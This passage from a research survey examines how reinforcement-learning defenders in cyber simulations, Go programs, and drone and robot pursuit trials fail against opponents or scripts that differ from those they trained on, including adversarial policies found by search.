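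Training with the intruder first is a better choice here than training on mixed orders. Compared with the specialists, the defender trained with the intruder first loses at most 3.8 points, while the one trained on mixed orders loses up to 12.6. A single demanding training condition can prepare a defender better than a mixture, as it seemed to do for one of Wang and Gursoy's drone policies.

### A less efficient intruder that does more damage

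*Beyond CAGE* (Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues, 2022) tested competition entries against intruders that differed slightly from those in training. In one test, the researchers added connections between the user and enterprise sections, which gave B-line a choice of routes. In another, they changed how Meander behaved.

Meander normally doesn't attack a machine it has already broken into, even if the defender has since removed it. It does try again if its latest attempt failed. RandomMeander, the modified version, attacks a random machine from those it knows about. It wastes turns on machines it already controls, so it should be easier to stop. Three untrained defenders did better against it than against Meander: one that only restores machines, one that acts at random and one that does nothing.

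The table shows how four of the six trained defenders scored in 100-step games. The ensemble takes a vote among 37 trained policies. The sequential defender trained on a series of different setups. The tuned defender is a single policy trained on an even mixture of B-line and Meander. The hierarchical defender uses one policy to choose an action and another to choose the machine.

| Defender | B-line | B-line with extra routes | Meander | RandomMeander |
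|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | −11.5 | −19.4 | −19.5 | −26.8 |
| Sequential | −19.8 | −29.8 | −18.2 | −24.7 |
| Tuned | −17.0 | −16.7 | −22.8 | −37.5 |
| Hierarchical | −17.7 | −16.8 | −57.9 | −42.1 |

The tuned defender did 64.5 percent worse against RandomMeander than against Meander, the largest drop of the six, but the extra routes hardly affected it. Evidently, a defender that can handle an intruder taking a new route can't necessarily handle one that behaves in a new way.

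Wolk and colleagues attribute much of RandomMeander's success to its attempts to retake machines it has lost, which the defenders had not seen in training. A defender trained against Meander can learn that a machine stays safe once cleaned, but this is true only because of how Meander is scripted. The researchers also noticed that their trained defenders did best against B-line, the most predictable intruder, and worst against RandomMeander, the least predictable.

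The hierarchical defender improved by 27.3 percent. Wolk and colleagues suggest that it may have been more robust because it was less closely tuned to each intruder's habits. But this improvement is weak evidence for hierarchical designs. The defender did poorly against Meander, and even after improving it scored below the tuned defender. It may also have improved only because RandomMeander wasted turns, which helped the untrained defenders too.

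Percentages can exaggerate these changes because good scores are close to zero. The tuned defender lost an extra 14.7 points, roughly the penalty for one and a half disruptions of the critical server. It still did far better than the untrained defenders, the best of which scored −175.2.

The study also doesn't show how much of that drop was avoidable, because the researchers didn't train a defender against RandomMeander. An intruder that returns to machines it has lost may be harder for any good defender to stop, since removing it works only temporarily.

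### Recognizing the wrong intruder

Some competition entries used another kind of hierarchy, in which a selector chooses among specialists, each trained for one script. Kiely and colleagues found that hierarchical entries generally did best in the competition, which used the same intruders that were available for training.

King and colleagues tested the winning entry, which has a selector of this kind, against slower versions of the two scripts. These "sleepy" intruders follow the same strategies but have a 50 percent chance of doing nothing at each step. In the worst case, the winning entry lost about 21 times as many points as before (a 1,982 percent fall in score), because the selector misidentified the slow Meander as B-line and chose the wrong specialist.

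Only the adversary's timing has changed, as with the late eavesdropper in the left-or-right game. The delay makes the intruder hard to recognize, even though it should help the defender.

King and colleagues' own defender is a single policy trained on an even mixture of the original scripts. It did about as well as before, or slightly better, against the slow Meander, and its score against the slow B-line improved by about 50 percent. They credit the defender's graph-based view of the network, but the comparison doesn't isolate that feature because the defender also has no selector that could pick the wrong specialist.

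### What training on a mixture leaves untested

Training on a mixture of intruders keeps a defender from relying on one intruder's habits against all of them, but the defender can still learn to recognize each script and exploit its habits separately. The test in MiniCAGE can't detect this, because both test intruders also appeared in training. The "random" attacker in *Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using Causal Modeling and Tree Search* (2024) is also just B-line half the time and Meander the other half.

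The tuned defender in *Beyond CAGE* had trained on such a mixture, yet changing one rule in Meander's script hurt its performance. A more convincing test would use scripts left out of training.

Even a wide selection of scripts covers only the behavior that its designers thought of. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026) tests one defender in a later and larger CAGE simulation. The defender scores −187 against the standard intruder, but between about −99 and −1,116 against variants of it. These scores reflect the difficulty of each intruder as well as any mismatch, so they aren't cross-test losses. They do show that a good score against one script is a poor guide to performance against others.

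RandomMeander and the sleepy intruders don't look for weaknesses in the defender either. Attackers that do can do much more damage. In *Trident* (2026), generated attack programs that adapt to the defender worsened the scores of four leading CAGE 4 defenders by 628 percent on average.

### How far networks resemble physical space

Connections limit where an intruder can go next in a network, just as a drone's speed limits where it can fly next. In both cases, the defender sees only part of what is happening, and training on one route gives it little experience of the others.

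An intruder can hold several machines at once, whereas a drone that flies toward the relay gives up its old position. Goel, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Cyber Defense in Dynamic Active Directories through Reinforcement Learning*, model an attacker that keeps every account and computer it has taken and can resume from any of them when an attempt fails. In MiniCAGE, the defender sees one of four access levels for each of 13 machines, which allows about 67 million combinations, but an intruder that always takes the same route produces very few of them.

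Movement through a network is also less certain. In the model by Goel and colleagues, each attempt to cross a connection can succeed, fail or expose the attacker, which ends the attack. Some connections exist only while a user is logged in, so the available routes change over time. The defender can block certain connections, and in CAGE it can remove the intruder from most machines. A jammer, by contrast, can make a position less useful to an eavesdropper but can't send the eavesdropper back to where it started.

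An eavesdropper ten meters off its expected path usually receives almost the same signal, so the jammer's planned response may still work. In a network, closeness is a much weaker guide to the right response, because two neighboring machines can run different operating systems and need different decoys. When Wolk and colleagues swapped two enterprise servers in the simulator without signaling the change to the defenders, every trained defender's total score worsened by at least 89 percent.

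Part of that fragility comes from how the defenders represent the network. Most have a fixed set of inputs for each machine. When King and colleagues shuffled the order of the machines, one defender fell to about the level of random play. The performance of two others, which process every machine by the same rule and tell machines apart by their connections, changed by less than 2 percent.

The CAGE results support the general claim that policies can come to depend on an opponent's habits. They can't be used to estimate how much secrecy a jammer would lose if an eavesdropper left its expected path, because a brief mistake at sea may expose a few seconds of data, while one in a network can give the intruder a machine that it keeps until the defender notices.

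## Experiments with opponents that learn

The scripted intruders in CAGE keep using the same tactics long after a defender has learned to beat them. An obvious remedy is to let the opponent learn too, so that a defender's tactic stops working once the opponent learns to counter it. This kind of training has produced very strong policies, including Go programs that play far better than any human. But a policy that beats every opponent it trained against can still lose most of its games to a new one.

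### Self-play

In *self-play*, a policy trains against a copy of itself or against an opponent that is learning at the same time. In the simplest version of a chase, the latest pursuer and evader play many simulated episodes, the algorithm adjusts both networks to score better, and the process repeats. The designer doesn't have to guess how the opponent will move. *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, trains an interceptor drone and its target together.

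Each network only has to beat the current version of its opponent, so it can lose the ability to beat earlier ones. A new version that beats the previous one therefore isn't necessarily better overall. This is why alternating training cycled in the left-or-right game. Wang, Gleave and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) that the same thing can happen in any game that resembles rock-paper-scissors, where every choice loses to some other choice.

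*Fictitious self-play* stores past versions of both sides and trains each side against randomly chosen stored versions of the other. For example, suppose both players in the left-or-right game start on the left, then in each later round play the best response to the other's whole record, staying put in a tie. The jammer covers the left for 3 rounds, the right for 10 and the left again for 18. The players never stop switching, but they switch less often over time, and each player's overall split between left and right approaches half and half, which is the equilibrium.

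This equilibrium holds across all the stored versions together, not for the latest one alone. In any one round the jammer still covers one side with certainty, so an eavesdropper that knew which side would escape it. To get the equilibrium's protection, a team would have to deploy a random mixture of the stored versions.

*Prioritized fictitious self-play* also draws on past versions, but it favors the ones that are hardest to beat. One way to do this is to choose version i with probability

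p(i) = (1 − wᵢ) / Σ(1 − wⱼ)

where wᵢ is the share of games that the current policy wins against version i, and the sum runs over all stored versions. A version that the policy beats half the time then comes up five times as often as one it beats 90 percent of the time. A version that always loses drops out of training. If the policy forgets how to beat that version, its probability rises again the next time the program measures the win rates. Opponents that were never in the store get no such protection.

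### Drones that chase each other

In *AgilePE*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the three methods in a simulated arena six meters square and three meters high. A pursuing drone tries to get close to an evading drone while keeping it inside a cone-shaped field of view, and the evader tries to leave the cone and get away. The main measure is the *in-view rate*, the share of time the evader spends inside the cone, so a higher rate favors the pursuer.

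The researchers tested successive versions of each learned drone against a scripted opponent. When both drones follow scripts, the in-view rate is 0.16. The table shows the first, best and last results for each method. Plain self-play ran from 1,000 to 30,000 training steps, and the other two methods each produced seven versions.

| Method | Evader: first | Evader: best | Evader: last | Pursuer: first | Pursuer: best | Pursuer: last |
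|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Fictitious | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Prioritized | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

(The paper's text credits the evader with the rise from 0.28 to 0.81, but a rise in this rate favors the pursuer. The table assigns the figures accordingly.)

The evader from plain self-play improved at first and then got much worse. The scripted pursuer had it in view 6 percent of the time after 5,000 to 10,000 steps, but 50 percent of the time after 30,000. By then, a simple scripted evader would have done better. Because the pursuer's script never changed, the evader must have lost a skill it once had. When the two learned drones met late in training, the in-view rate passed 90 percent in every run. Tang and colleagues interpret this as a collapse of the evader's strategy.

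Fictitious self-play avoided the decline. Prioritized self-play produced the strongest pursuer, whose final version kept every past version of the evader in view at least 82 percent of the time. But the evader from the same training worsened against the scripted pursuer, going from 0.08 to 0.58 in the middle of training and recovering only to 0.30. Tang and colleagues attribute the loss to specialization, saying that practice against difficult learned opponents left the drones slightly more vulnerable to simple ones. For this evader the loss was more than slight, and it also ended up worse than the script.

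The evidence is too weak to conclude that uniform sampling is safer than prioritized sampling, because the tables give a single figure for each version, without a margin of error. The paper also describes the prioritized method inconsistently. In one passage, each drone concentrates on past opponents that it usually beats, and in another on those that it usually loses to.

Some of the tactics the drones learned also depended on the opponent. Against the scripted pursuer, which always heads straight for its target, an evader dashed behind it, slowed down until the pursuer began to turn, and circled to stay in its blind spot. This works because the pursuer turns slowly and doesn't anticipate the evader's moves. Tang and colleagues saw similar maneuvers when they flew the policies on real quadrotors, but they don't report win rates for those flights.

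### Practice against an equilibrium opponent

In a small enough game, a program can calculate an opponent that has no exploitable habits. *Equilibrium Policy Generalization* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this for chases on a *graph*, a set of points joined by lines, like street corners joined by streets. At each step, every player moves to a neighboring point or stays put. In the basic version, two pursuers win as soon as one of them is next to the evader. Lu and colleagues object to earlier research in which the evader always took the shortest path to an exit, because a policy trained against such an evader is easier for an intelligent opponent to exploit.

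Their program works backward from the end of the chase. It assigns D = 0 to every position in which the pursuers have already won. For any other position s,

D(s) = 1 + min max D(s′)

where the minimum runs over the pursuers' moves, the maximum over the evader's, and s′ is the resulting position. D is the number of steps to capture when both sides play as well as possible. With two pursuers and 500 points, the calculation takes about ten seconds.

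The exact solution applies to only one graph, so the researchers trained a neural network that could chase evaders on new graphs. They trained it on 152 graphs, each with its own equilibrium evader. The network received a reward for each capture, and a second term in the training objective made its moves more like those of the equilibrium pursuers.

That second term addresses a difficulty with equilibrium opponents. Like the random eavesdropper in the left-or-right game, equilibrium opponents may give a defender no reason to become unpredictable. Lu and colleagues argue for them on the more limited ground that a policy that does badly against one can't be robust. Training became less efficient when Lu and colleagues removed the pull toward equilibrium moves.

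The network was tested on ten new graphs, including street maps of the areas around Times Square and the Sydney Opera House. The exact equilibrium pursuers always caught the equilibrium evader on all ten. The learned pursuers caught it in 60 to 100 percent of chases, depending on the map, and averaged 85 percent, 15 points below the best possible result. Pursuers that always took the shortest path toward the evader averaged 27 percent. The learned pursuers' shortfall reflects the change of map rather than a change in the evader's behavior, because the evader also played its equilibrium policy in training.

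Next, the researchers froze the learned pursuers and trained a new evader on each test map to escape them. The pursuers still caught these evaders in 56 to 100 percent of chases. On six of the ten maps, however, the newly trained evader escaped less often than the equilibrium evader. A true best response should escape at least as often as any other evader, so the training probably failed to find one. The pursuers' worst-case capture rates could therefore be lower than these tests show.

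An exact equilibrium is reliable only in the game it was calculated for. Lu and colleagues changed the rules so that both pursuers had to be next to the evader at once. The exact pursuers kept following their old policy and retained 2 to 29 percent of their successful chases, while the learned pursuers retained 40 to 94 percent. On another graph, with so many connections that two pursuers can't guarantee a capture, the exact method succeeded in 10 percent of chases and the learned policy in 44 percent. The exact method always makes the same move in the same position, whereas the learned policy randomizes.

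These results make equilibrium opponents look promising, but the researchers didn't train the same network against a scripted evader for comparison. The network's inputs also explain some of the performance, which dropped sharply when map coordinates replaced the distances between points. Both sides also see every player's position at all times, which would not be possible with an eavesdropper at sea.

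### Searching for an opponent that wins

Another way to test a policy is to freeze it and train an opponent solely to beat it. Gleave and colleagues did this with simulated robots that had learned by self-play against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents. The frozen policies, which the researchers call *victims*, had trained for at least 680 million time steps, compared with 20 million for the new opponents.

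In one game, a human-shaped runner tries to cross a finish line while a blocker tries to stop it. The ordinary blocker won 47 percent of the time, and the new one won 86 percent. The new blocker never stood up but lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why, the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner by replacing it with a fixed, typical starting position. As expected, the runner did worse against the ordinary blocker, losing 78 percent of the time, but it won 99 percent of the time against the new one. The new blocker had evidently been winning through what the runner saw, not by blocking well. The activity inside the runner's network when it faced the new blocker also looked very different from its activity against ordinary opponents.

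The attack was less effective in sumo wrestling, where a robot loses if it falls and so can't win by lying down. The new opponent learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88 percent of matches while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the new opponent won 62 and 45 percent of matches, less often than the ordinary opponents did. The attack worked poorly with four-legged robots, whose bodies have fewer joints. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a policy is more vulnerable when the opponent controls more of the policy's observations.

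Retraining the runner against the new blocker cut that blocker's win rate to about 10 percent. A runner trained only against this blocker lost its ability to deal with the ordinary one. A runner trained against both did better, but the ordinary blocker's win rate still rose from 48 to 57 percent. When the researchers repeated the search against the retrained runners, they found further blockers that won at least as often as the first. These blockers tripped the runner by lying in its way, whereas the first had confused it from a distance. Retraining had apparently removed one kind of weakness and left another.

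Bui and colleagues later found stronger opponents for the same games by also training a model to predict the victim's moves. They report that retraining victims against these opponents also made them substantially more resilient to opponents found by other search methods. Training against a stronger attack may therefore protect against a wider range of attacks, as training against the more powerful jammer seemed to in Wang and Gursoy's tests.

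### Go programs that lose to a weak player

The robot policies were well below human ability, so their weaknesses might have come from a lack of skill. Wang and colleagues therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo learns by self-play and searches through possible continuations before each move. The size of the search, measured in *visits*, strongly affects how well it plays.

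The first attack tricked KataGo into ending the game too early. It won 99.9 percent of games, but only when KataGo played without searching. After the researchers added a rule that prevented the mistake, they trained a second opponent, which led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. This opponent won 97 percent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, where KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. At 10 million visits, which take more than an hour per move on good home hardware, the opponent still won 72 percent of 50 games.

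Human amateurs can beat this opponent easily. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99 percent for most of the game, and often fell only one move before it lost the ring. A program can be far better than any human on average and still misjudge positions that a beginner could learn to handle.

KataGo's developer and later researchers tried several defenses. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested networks released up to May 2024 and two defenses of their own. The table shows how often the attacker won.

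| Defense | Known attack | Newly trained attack |
|---|---|---|
| Rule against ending the game early | 0 of 1,000 games | 96% at 4,096 visits |
| Some practice games start from ring positions | 0 of 50 games at 32 visits | 47% at 4,096 visits; 56% at 65,536 visits against a later network |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defense | Low single digits | 81% at 512 visits |
| Different type of neural network | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

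Every defense worked well against the attack it was built for, or at least against existing attacks, but a new search found attacks that beat each one. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. The differences are subtle to a human, but the program failed to carry over what it had learned from one variation to the next.

The nine-round defense resembles the alternating training described in earlier sections, except that the program's training data still included games against all earlier attackers. The final version beat all of those attackers, but the new attacker that won 81 percent of games had used less than 5 percent of the computation spent on training the defended program.

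The defenses still made attacks harder. The same attacker won 4 percent of games when the program searched 4,096 positions, but the attacker from the last of the nine rounds won 42 percent even when the program searched 65,536. In the alternating training, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program completely, if researchers can find ways to produce them with less computation.

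They suspect that self-play is part of the cause. An opponent that is equally strong and evaluates positions the same way also shares the program's blind spots, so nothing leads it to steer the game toward them. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, with methods such as PSRO, but they didn't test whether this would remove the weakness.

### When a bystander causes the failure

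All of these searches control the victim's direct opponent. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead trained agents that take no part in the contest. In the battle game StarCraft II, the victims fight a computer-controlled enemy while neutral units move around them. In a driving simulator, the neutral agents are other cars. The table shows how often the victims succeeded.

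| Victims' task | Without neutral agents | With neutral agents |
|---|---|---|
| One soldier against one | 100% | 4% |
| One large unit against 30 small ones | 100% | 10% |
| Eight soldiers against eight | 95% | 8% |
| Ten mixed units against ten | 96% | 0% |
| Three cars on a highway | 100% | 12% |
| One car at an intersection | 72% | 28% |

Extra units or cars might get in the way even if they haven't learned to cause trouble. The researchers also trained neutral agents with a reward from earlier attack research, which provides a partial check. In the battle between groups of eight soldiers, these agents lowered the win rate by about 20 percent, compared with 80 percent for the new method, so most of the harm there must have come from what the neutral agents learned. At the intersection the difference was much smaller, 30 percent compared with 45 percent, so the presence of more cars may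 explain much of the failure.

In one StarCraft task, retraining raised the victims' win rate under attack from 0 to 80 percent but lowered their win rate without an attack from 95 to 35 percent. A defense designed for two-player contests kept the win rate in the one-soldier game at 82 percent, but the rate fell to 38 percent after the researchers changed the number of neutral agents and retrained them.

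For a jamming drone, the equivalent would be a boat or another drone that disrupts the jammer's flight without intercepting the ship's data. Even a perfect model of the eavesdropper would not prepare the jammer for this disruption.

### Would a real adversary find the weakness?

A successful search proves that a weakness exists, but the win rates in these experiments don't measure how often a real adversary would come across it. A blocker that wins 86 percent of its games isn't a typical opponent, because it comes from a search through a huge number of possible behaviors for one that works.

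Opponents without a goal rarely produce such behavior. In the runner-and-blocker game and in sumo, robots that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1 percent of their games against Gleave and colleagues' victims. But they won 30 to 50 percent in a penalty shootout, so some policies fail without a deliberate attack. KataGo had been in public use since 2019, including by many enthusiasts and professionals, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited either weakness before their search.

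The searchers also had advantages that many adversaries lack. They could play as many games as they liked against a victim that never changed, and Wang and colleagues could check how KataGo's network would respond to any position. Their ring attack took about 2,200 days of computing on a single graphics processor, or 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo, though the simpler attack took only 20 days. To practice on this scale, an eavesdropper at sea would need a copy of the jammer's software or a good enough simulator.

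A weakness can be much easier to exploit than to find. The program that learned to beat KataGo won 6.1 percent of its games against another strong Go program, Leela Zero, and 3.5 percent against a third, ELF OpenGo. But one of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied that program's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90 percent of the time without computer help. Other players have since used the ring attack against several more programs. A frozen policy that has gone years without an incident may therefore still have a weakness that nobody has published, and the risk can rise suddenly once someone does.

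## Trials with physical robots and ranger patrols

The most direct test of whether predefined paths weaken trained policies in deployment would be to train one policy against a predefined path and another against varied movement, then run both against the same real opponent. We know of no published study that does this, even among the trials from 2025 and 2026. In some drone trials, the interceptors are real but their target is a computer program. One group had a robot chase real people but did not measure its performance, and the largest field tests, against poachers, did not use reinforcement learning.

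### An interceptor that misses a hovering target

In *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, Gavin, Lacroix and Bronz simulate a drone that carries a stiff circular net and tries to catch an equally maneuverable drone. Each policy sets its drone's total thrust and rotation rates 100 times a second instead of choosing a velocity or destination. The target learned to dive, feint and stop suddenly, and the interceptor learned to catch it while banking at more than 45 degrees.

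The two policies trained together, each against the other's latest version. The researchers then ran 10,000 ten-second episodes for every pairing of three interceptors and three targets. One rule-based interceptor uses pure pursuit, flying straight at the target's current position. The other uses proportional navigation, a missile-guidance method that steers onto a collision course. One rule-based target hovers in place, and the other flies away from the interceptor and the walls.

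The small arena is 8 meters square and 5 meters high, and the large one is 40 meters square and 14 meters high. Each arena has its own pair of learned policies. Each table cell gives the percentage of episodes in which the interceptor caught the target, the percentage in which only the interceptor crashed, and the average time to a catch in seconds. Episodes without a catch count as 10 seconds.

| Arena | Target | Pure pursuit | Proportional navigation | Learned interceptor |
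|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Hovering | 96.4 / 0.0 / 2.1 | 97.4 / 0.1 / 2.0 | 90.7 / 5.6 / 2.6 |
| Small | Scripted escape | 19.5 / 47.9 / 8.3 | 19.6 / 42.0 / 8.5 | 71.8 / 6.6 / 4.2 |
| Small | Learned | 58.3 / 39.3 / 5.3 | 37.7 / 59.8 / 6.9 | 78.8 / 14.2 / 3.8 |
| Large | Hovering | 100 / 0.0 / 6.7 | 97.5 / 0.0 / 2.7 | 20.7 / 1.6 / 9.0 |
| Large | Scripted escape | 15.9 / 53.2 / 8.7 | 68.8 / 1.0 / 5.0 | 34.0 / 42.3 / 7.6 |
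| Large | Learned | 24.6 / 73.5 / 8.3 | 49.2 / 27.1 / 6.7 | 66.5 / 17.2 / 6.6 |

The learned interceptor is the best of the three against the learned target in both arenas. In the large arena, though, it catches the hovering target in only 20.7 percent of episodes. It runs out of time in 74 percent and rarely crashes.

Pure pursuit catches a hovering target every time, so the best possible catch rate is 100 percent, and the learned interceptor falls 79 points short of it. Against the scripted escape in the large arena, proportional navigation does better than the learned interceptor, which therefore falls at least 35 points short of the best possible rate.

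Gavin and colleagues attribute the failure to overfitting. The training target was always trying to escape, so the interceptor probably never encountered a stationary one. The interceptor also has no memory, so it can observe that the target isn't moving now, but not that it has been still for several seconds. It therefore has to be ready for an escape at any moment. The researchers think that the small arena's walls more often kept the training target close to stationary, which would explain why the interceptor trained there can catch a hovering one.

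A policy trained against a learning opponent can therefore do badly against a simpler one. For example, a jammer trained only against evasive eavesdroppers might perform poorly against one that hovers beside the ship.

### Pursuers that trained on a script

Gavin and Bronz (2026), in *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured the opposite mismatch, where pursuers train against a simple opponent and then face an agile one. In their simulation, three drones with nets hunt a single evader. One team trained only against a scripted evader that flies away from its pursuers, another trained by plain self-play, and a third by prioritized self-play. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which each team caught the evader, for four of the evaders tested.

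| Evader | Team trained on the script | Team from plain self-play | Team from prioritized self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted | 65.2 | 69.3 | 88.1 |
| Trained against scripted pursuers | 43.9 | 62.5 | 91.3 |
| From plain self-play | 23.0 | 50.9 | 93.3 |
| From prioritized self-play | 3.5 | 22.5 | 88.4 |

The team trained on the script almost never catches the strongest evader. In 84 percent of episodes against it, one of the pursuers crashes while the evader stays in the air.

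The team from prioritized self-play has a catch rate 85 percentage points higher against the same evader. Part of that gap reflects better training in general, because this team is also 23 points better against the scripted evader. The remaining 62 points or so appear only when the evader changes. The best team catches the strongest evader about as often as the scripted one, so the strongest evader isn't inherently harder to catch.

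The best team had an advantage against the strongest evader because it had trained against earlier versions of it, but it also did well against the other three evaders in the table, which it hadn't trained against. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that training on a single script can ruin a pursuit policy, at least in simulation. It doesn't show how training on a predefined path would compare, because the script reacts to the pursuers.

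### Real pursuers and simulated targets

Gavin and colleagues also flew their interceptor in an indoor arena the size of the small simulated one. The interceptor was a real drone, but its target was simulated for safety. Cameras around the arena measured the drone's position 200 times a second, and the policy controlled the drone by radio without further training.

The interceptor caught the simulated target seven times in 28 seconds and never crashed. That is one catch every four seconds, close to the simulated average of 3.8, although the two figures aren't strictly comparable because every simulated episode started from new random positions. Over each hundredth of a second, the real drone typically ended up within about a centimeter of where the simulator predicted. The flight is good evidence that the simulator models the interceptor's physics well, but it provides no evidence about how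 the interceptor would perform against unfamiliar opponents, because the target used the policy that the interceptor had trained against.

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024) used a similar setup in *Online Planning for Multi-UAV Pursuit-Evasion in Unknown Environments Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, where three small drones chase a faster evader among pillars. When pillars hide the evader from all three drones, an LSTM predicts its next positions from the recent history of the chase, and the policy receives these predictions along with its ordinary observations. The researchers trained the LSTM by comparing its predictions with where the evader went in simulation.

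Unlike Huang and colleagues, they measured how much the prediction helps. The table shows capture rates in two pillar arrangements not used in training. The layout generator picks training layouts that the team can solve sometimes but not reliably.

| Training method | Evader starts hidden | Three escape routes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard algorithm | 78.3% | 61.7% |
| With layout generator | 96.7% | 72.7% |
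| With prediction | 100% | 88.6% |
| With both | 100% | 100% |

The evader's predicted next position was off by 5 to 11 centimeters on average, depending on the layout, and a pursuer only has to get within 30 centimeters of the evader. Prediction clearly helped, but the evader followed a script, flying at constant speed in whatever direction took it away from the pursuers, pillars and walls. The "unseen scenarios" in the paper have new pillars and starting positions but the same script. The LSTM may have learned the script itself, which would help it locate a hidden evader that follows the script but mislead it about one that waits behind a pillar or doubles back.

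The researchers varied only the evader's speed. The pursuers had trained against a single speed and still caught faster evaders at a high rate. That result is encouraging for small errors in an adversary's assumed abilities, but the faster evaders still followed the same script for turning away from their pursuers.

In the physical trials, three real drones chased a virtual evader and received its exact position whenever they had a clear view of it. Across the four layouts, the average chase over five flights took 320 to 442 control steps, compared with 259 to 478 in simulation. An earlier version of the policy, which had no reward for smooth control, failed in all four layouts because its aggressive commands made the drones unstable and they crashed. The virtual evader followed the same rule in both cases, so these failures came from the drones' physics rather than the evader's behavior.

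Other trials, including the flights by Tang and colleagues mentioned earlier, use real machines on both sides but report no scores. *Policy Gradient with Self-Attention for Model-Free Distributed Nonlinear Multi-Agent Games* (2025) describes chases between teams of three small wheeled robots. The robots run software that prevents collisions, so a game can end because they block each other in a tight space. The outcome is then weak evidence of how well either team's policy works.

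### Inferring an evader's intent from a camera

Bajcsy and colleagues let their four-legged robot chase real people. The robot relies on a single onboard camera, so it loses track of anyone who steps out of view, and it can't observe where a person plans to go.

The researchers first tried to train a policy by reinforcement learning on position estimates like those the camera provides, but it never did better than chance. They believe the policy had too much to learn at once, because it had to estimate the evader's position, predict the evader's route and steer toward the evader. They therefore divided the training into two stages.

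The first stage trains a *teacher*, which exists only in simulation. The teacher knows the evader's exact position and its path over the next four seconds, information that no real robot could have. A small encoder network compresses that path into eight numbers:

z = encoder(evader's path over the next four seconds)

These numbers represent the evader's *intent*. Nobody assigns them a meaning, though they might reflect where the evader is heading or how fast it can go. Reinforcement learning trains the encoder and the teacher together, so z comes to contain whatever information about the future helps the robot catch the evader.

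The second stage trains the *student*, which runs on the real robot. Software detects the evader in the camera image and estimates its position. A *Kalman filter*, a standard tracking method, combines each sighting with earlier ones and calculates how uncertain the estimate is. The student's own encoder, an LSTM, then has to infer the intent from the past:

ẑ = encoder(past position estimates, their uncertainties and the robot's own actions)

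During this stage, the teacher supplies the correct intent and action for the situations the student gets into, and the student learns to reproduce both. Some of those situations result from the student's own mistakes, so it also practices recovering from them. The student learned to turn and search when it didn't know where the evader was, and to run toward where it expected the evader to be.

Memory alone wasn't enough to produce good predictions. In the weaving-path test described earlier, another pursuer had the same kind of LSTM but didn't learn from the evader's future path. It did better than a pursuer with no memory but still had trouble inferring the evader's intent. The pursuer that learned from future paths reached a higher reward and trained about ten times faster.

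### Which evader to practice against

The student can learn about intent only from the evaders in its simulator, so Bajcsy and colleagues compared three kinds. The random evader picks a speed and a turning rate, holds them for one to three seconds, then repeats. The learning evader used reinforcement learning to escape a pursuer already trained on the random evader. The game-optimal evader follows an exact solution of the chase, calculated assuming that both sides can always see each other.

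The researchers trained a separate teacher and student for each evader and tested them from 500 random starting positions. The teachers, which knew the exact positions, caught the random and learning evaders equally fast, but the game-optimal evader was harder to catch. All the students did worse than their teachers because they had to rely on uncertain position estimates. The drop was largest for the student trained against the game-optimal evader, because its teacher's strategy assumed perfect sight.

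The researchers also tested each pursuer against the evaders it hadn't trained on. The game-trained pursuer appeared to take about as long to catch the random evader as it did to catch the game-optimal one, even though the random evader doesn't try to escape. Bajcsy and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to a narrow set of skillful maneuvers. They show capture times as colored maps, without averages, so the size of the performance loss is hard to judge.

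Equilibrium opponents seemed good to train against in experiments by Lu and colleagues, where the players could always see each other. They may be much less useful when the real defender has to search for its adversary.

The researchers then tested how quickly the students could adapt to the weaving evader, which was new to all of them. With five minutes of new data, the random-trained student caught it three times as often as before. The learning-trained student did well at first but needed more data to improve, and the game-trained student failed to adapt. Bajcsy and colleagues conclude that broad experience is more useful than specialized experience when a robot has to adjust quickly.

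The comparison with the game-trained student isn't entirely fair. The game solution has no encoder and so provides no intent to match, which meant that during adaptation this student learned only from the correct actions, while the others learned from the correct intent. This difference may explain some of the game-trained student's failure.

### Chases with real people

Outdoors, the robot chased either a person or a second four-legged robot that a person controlled remotely. The evaders followed no script and could move in ways the simulated ones couldn't.

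Bajcsy and colleagues describe these chases without reporting capture rates or times. The random-trained and learning-trained pursuers behaved similarly, though the learning-trained one reacted faster and anticipated slightly better. The game-trained pursuer took long detours. This ranking matches the simulations but is based on the researchers' impressions.

The random-trained pursuer showed more signs of strategy against the other robot than against a person. The researchers attribute this to the robot's motion, which is closer than a person's to that of the simulated evader. A training opponent can therefore be unrealistic in how its body moves as well as in the route it chooses. A drone simulator that lets an eavesdropper turn on the spot could cause a similar problem even if the assumed route were right.

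The people weren't especially determined opponents. They dodged when the robot came close but didn't plan far ahead. Even so, one person escaped by deliberately staying out of the camera's view. Someone who had studied the robot for a week might have found more such tricks, and a test with that kind of opponent would tell us more about how the robot would perform against a real adversary.

### Predicting where poachers set snares

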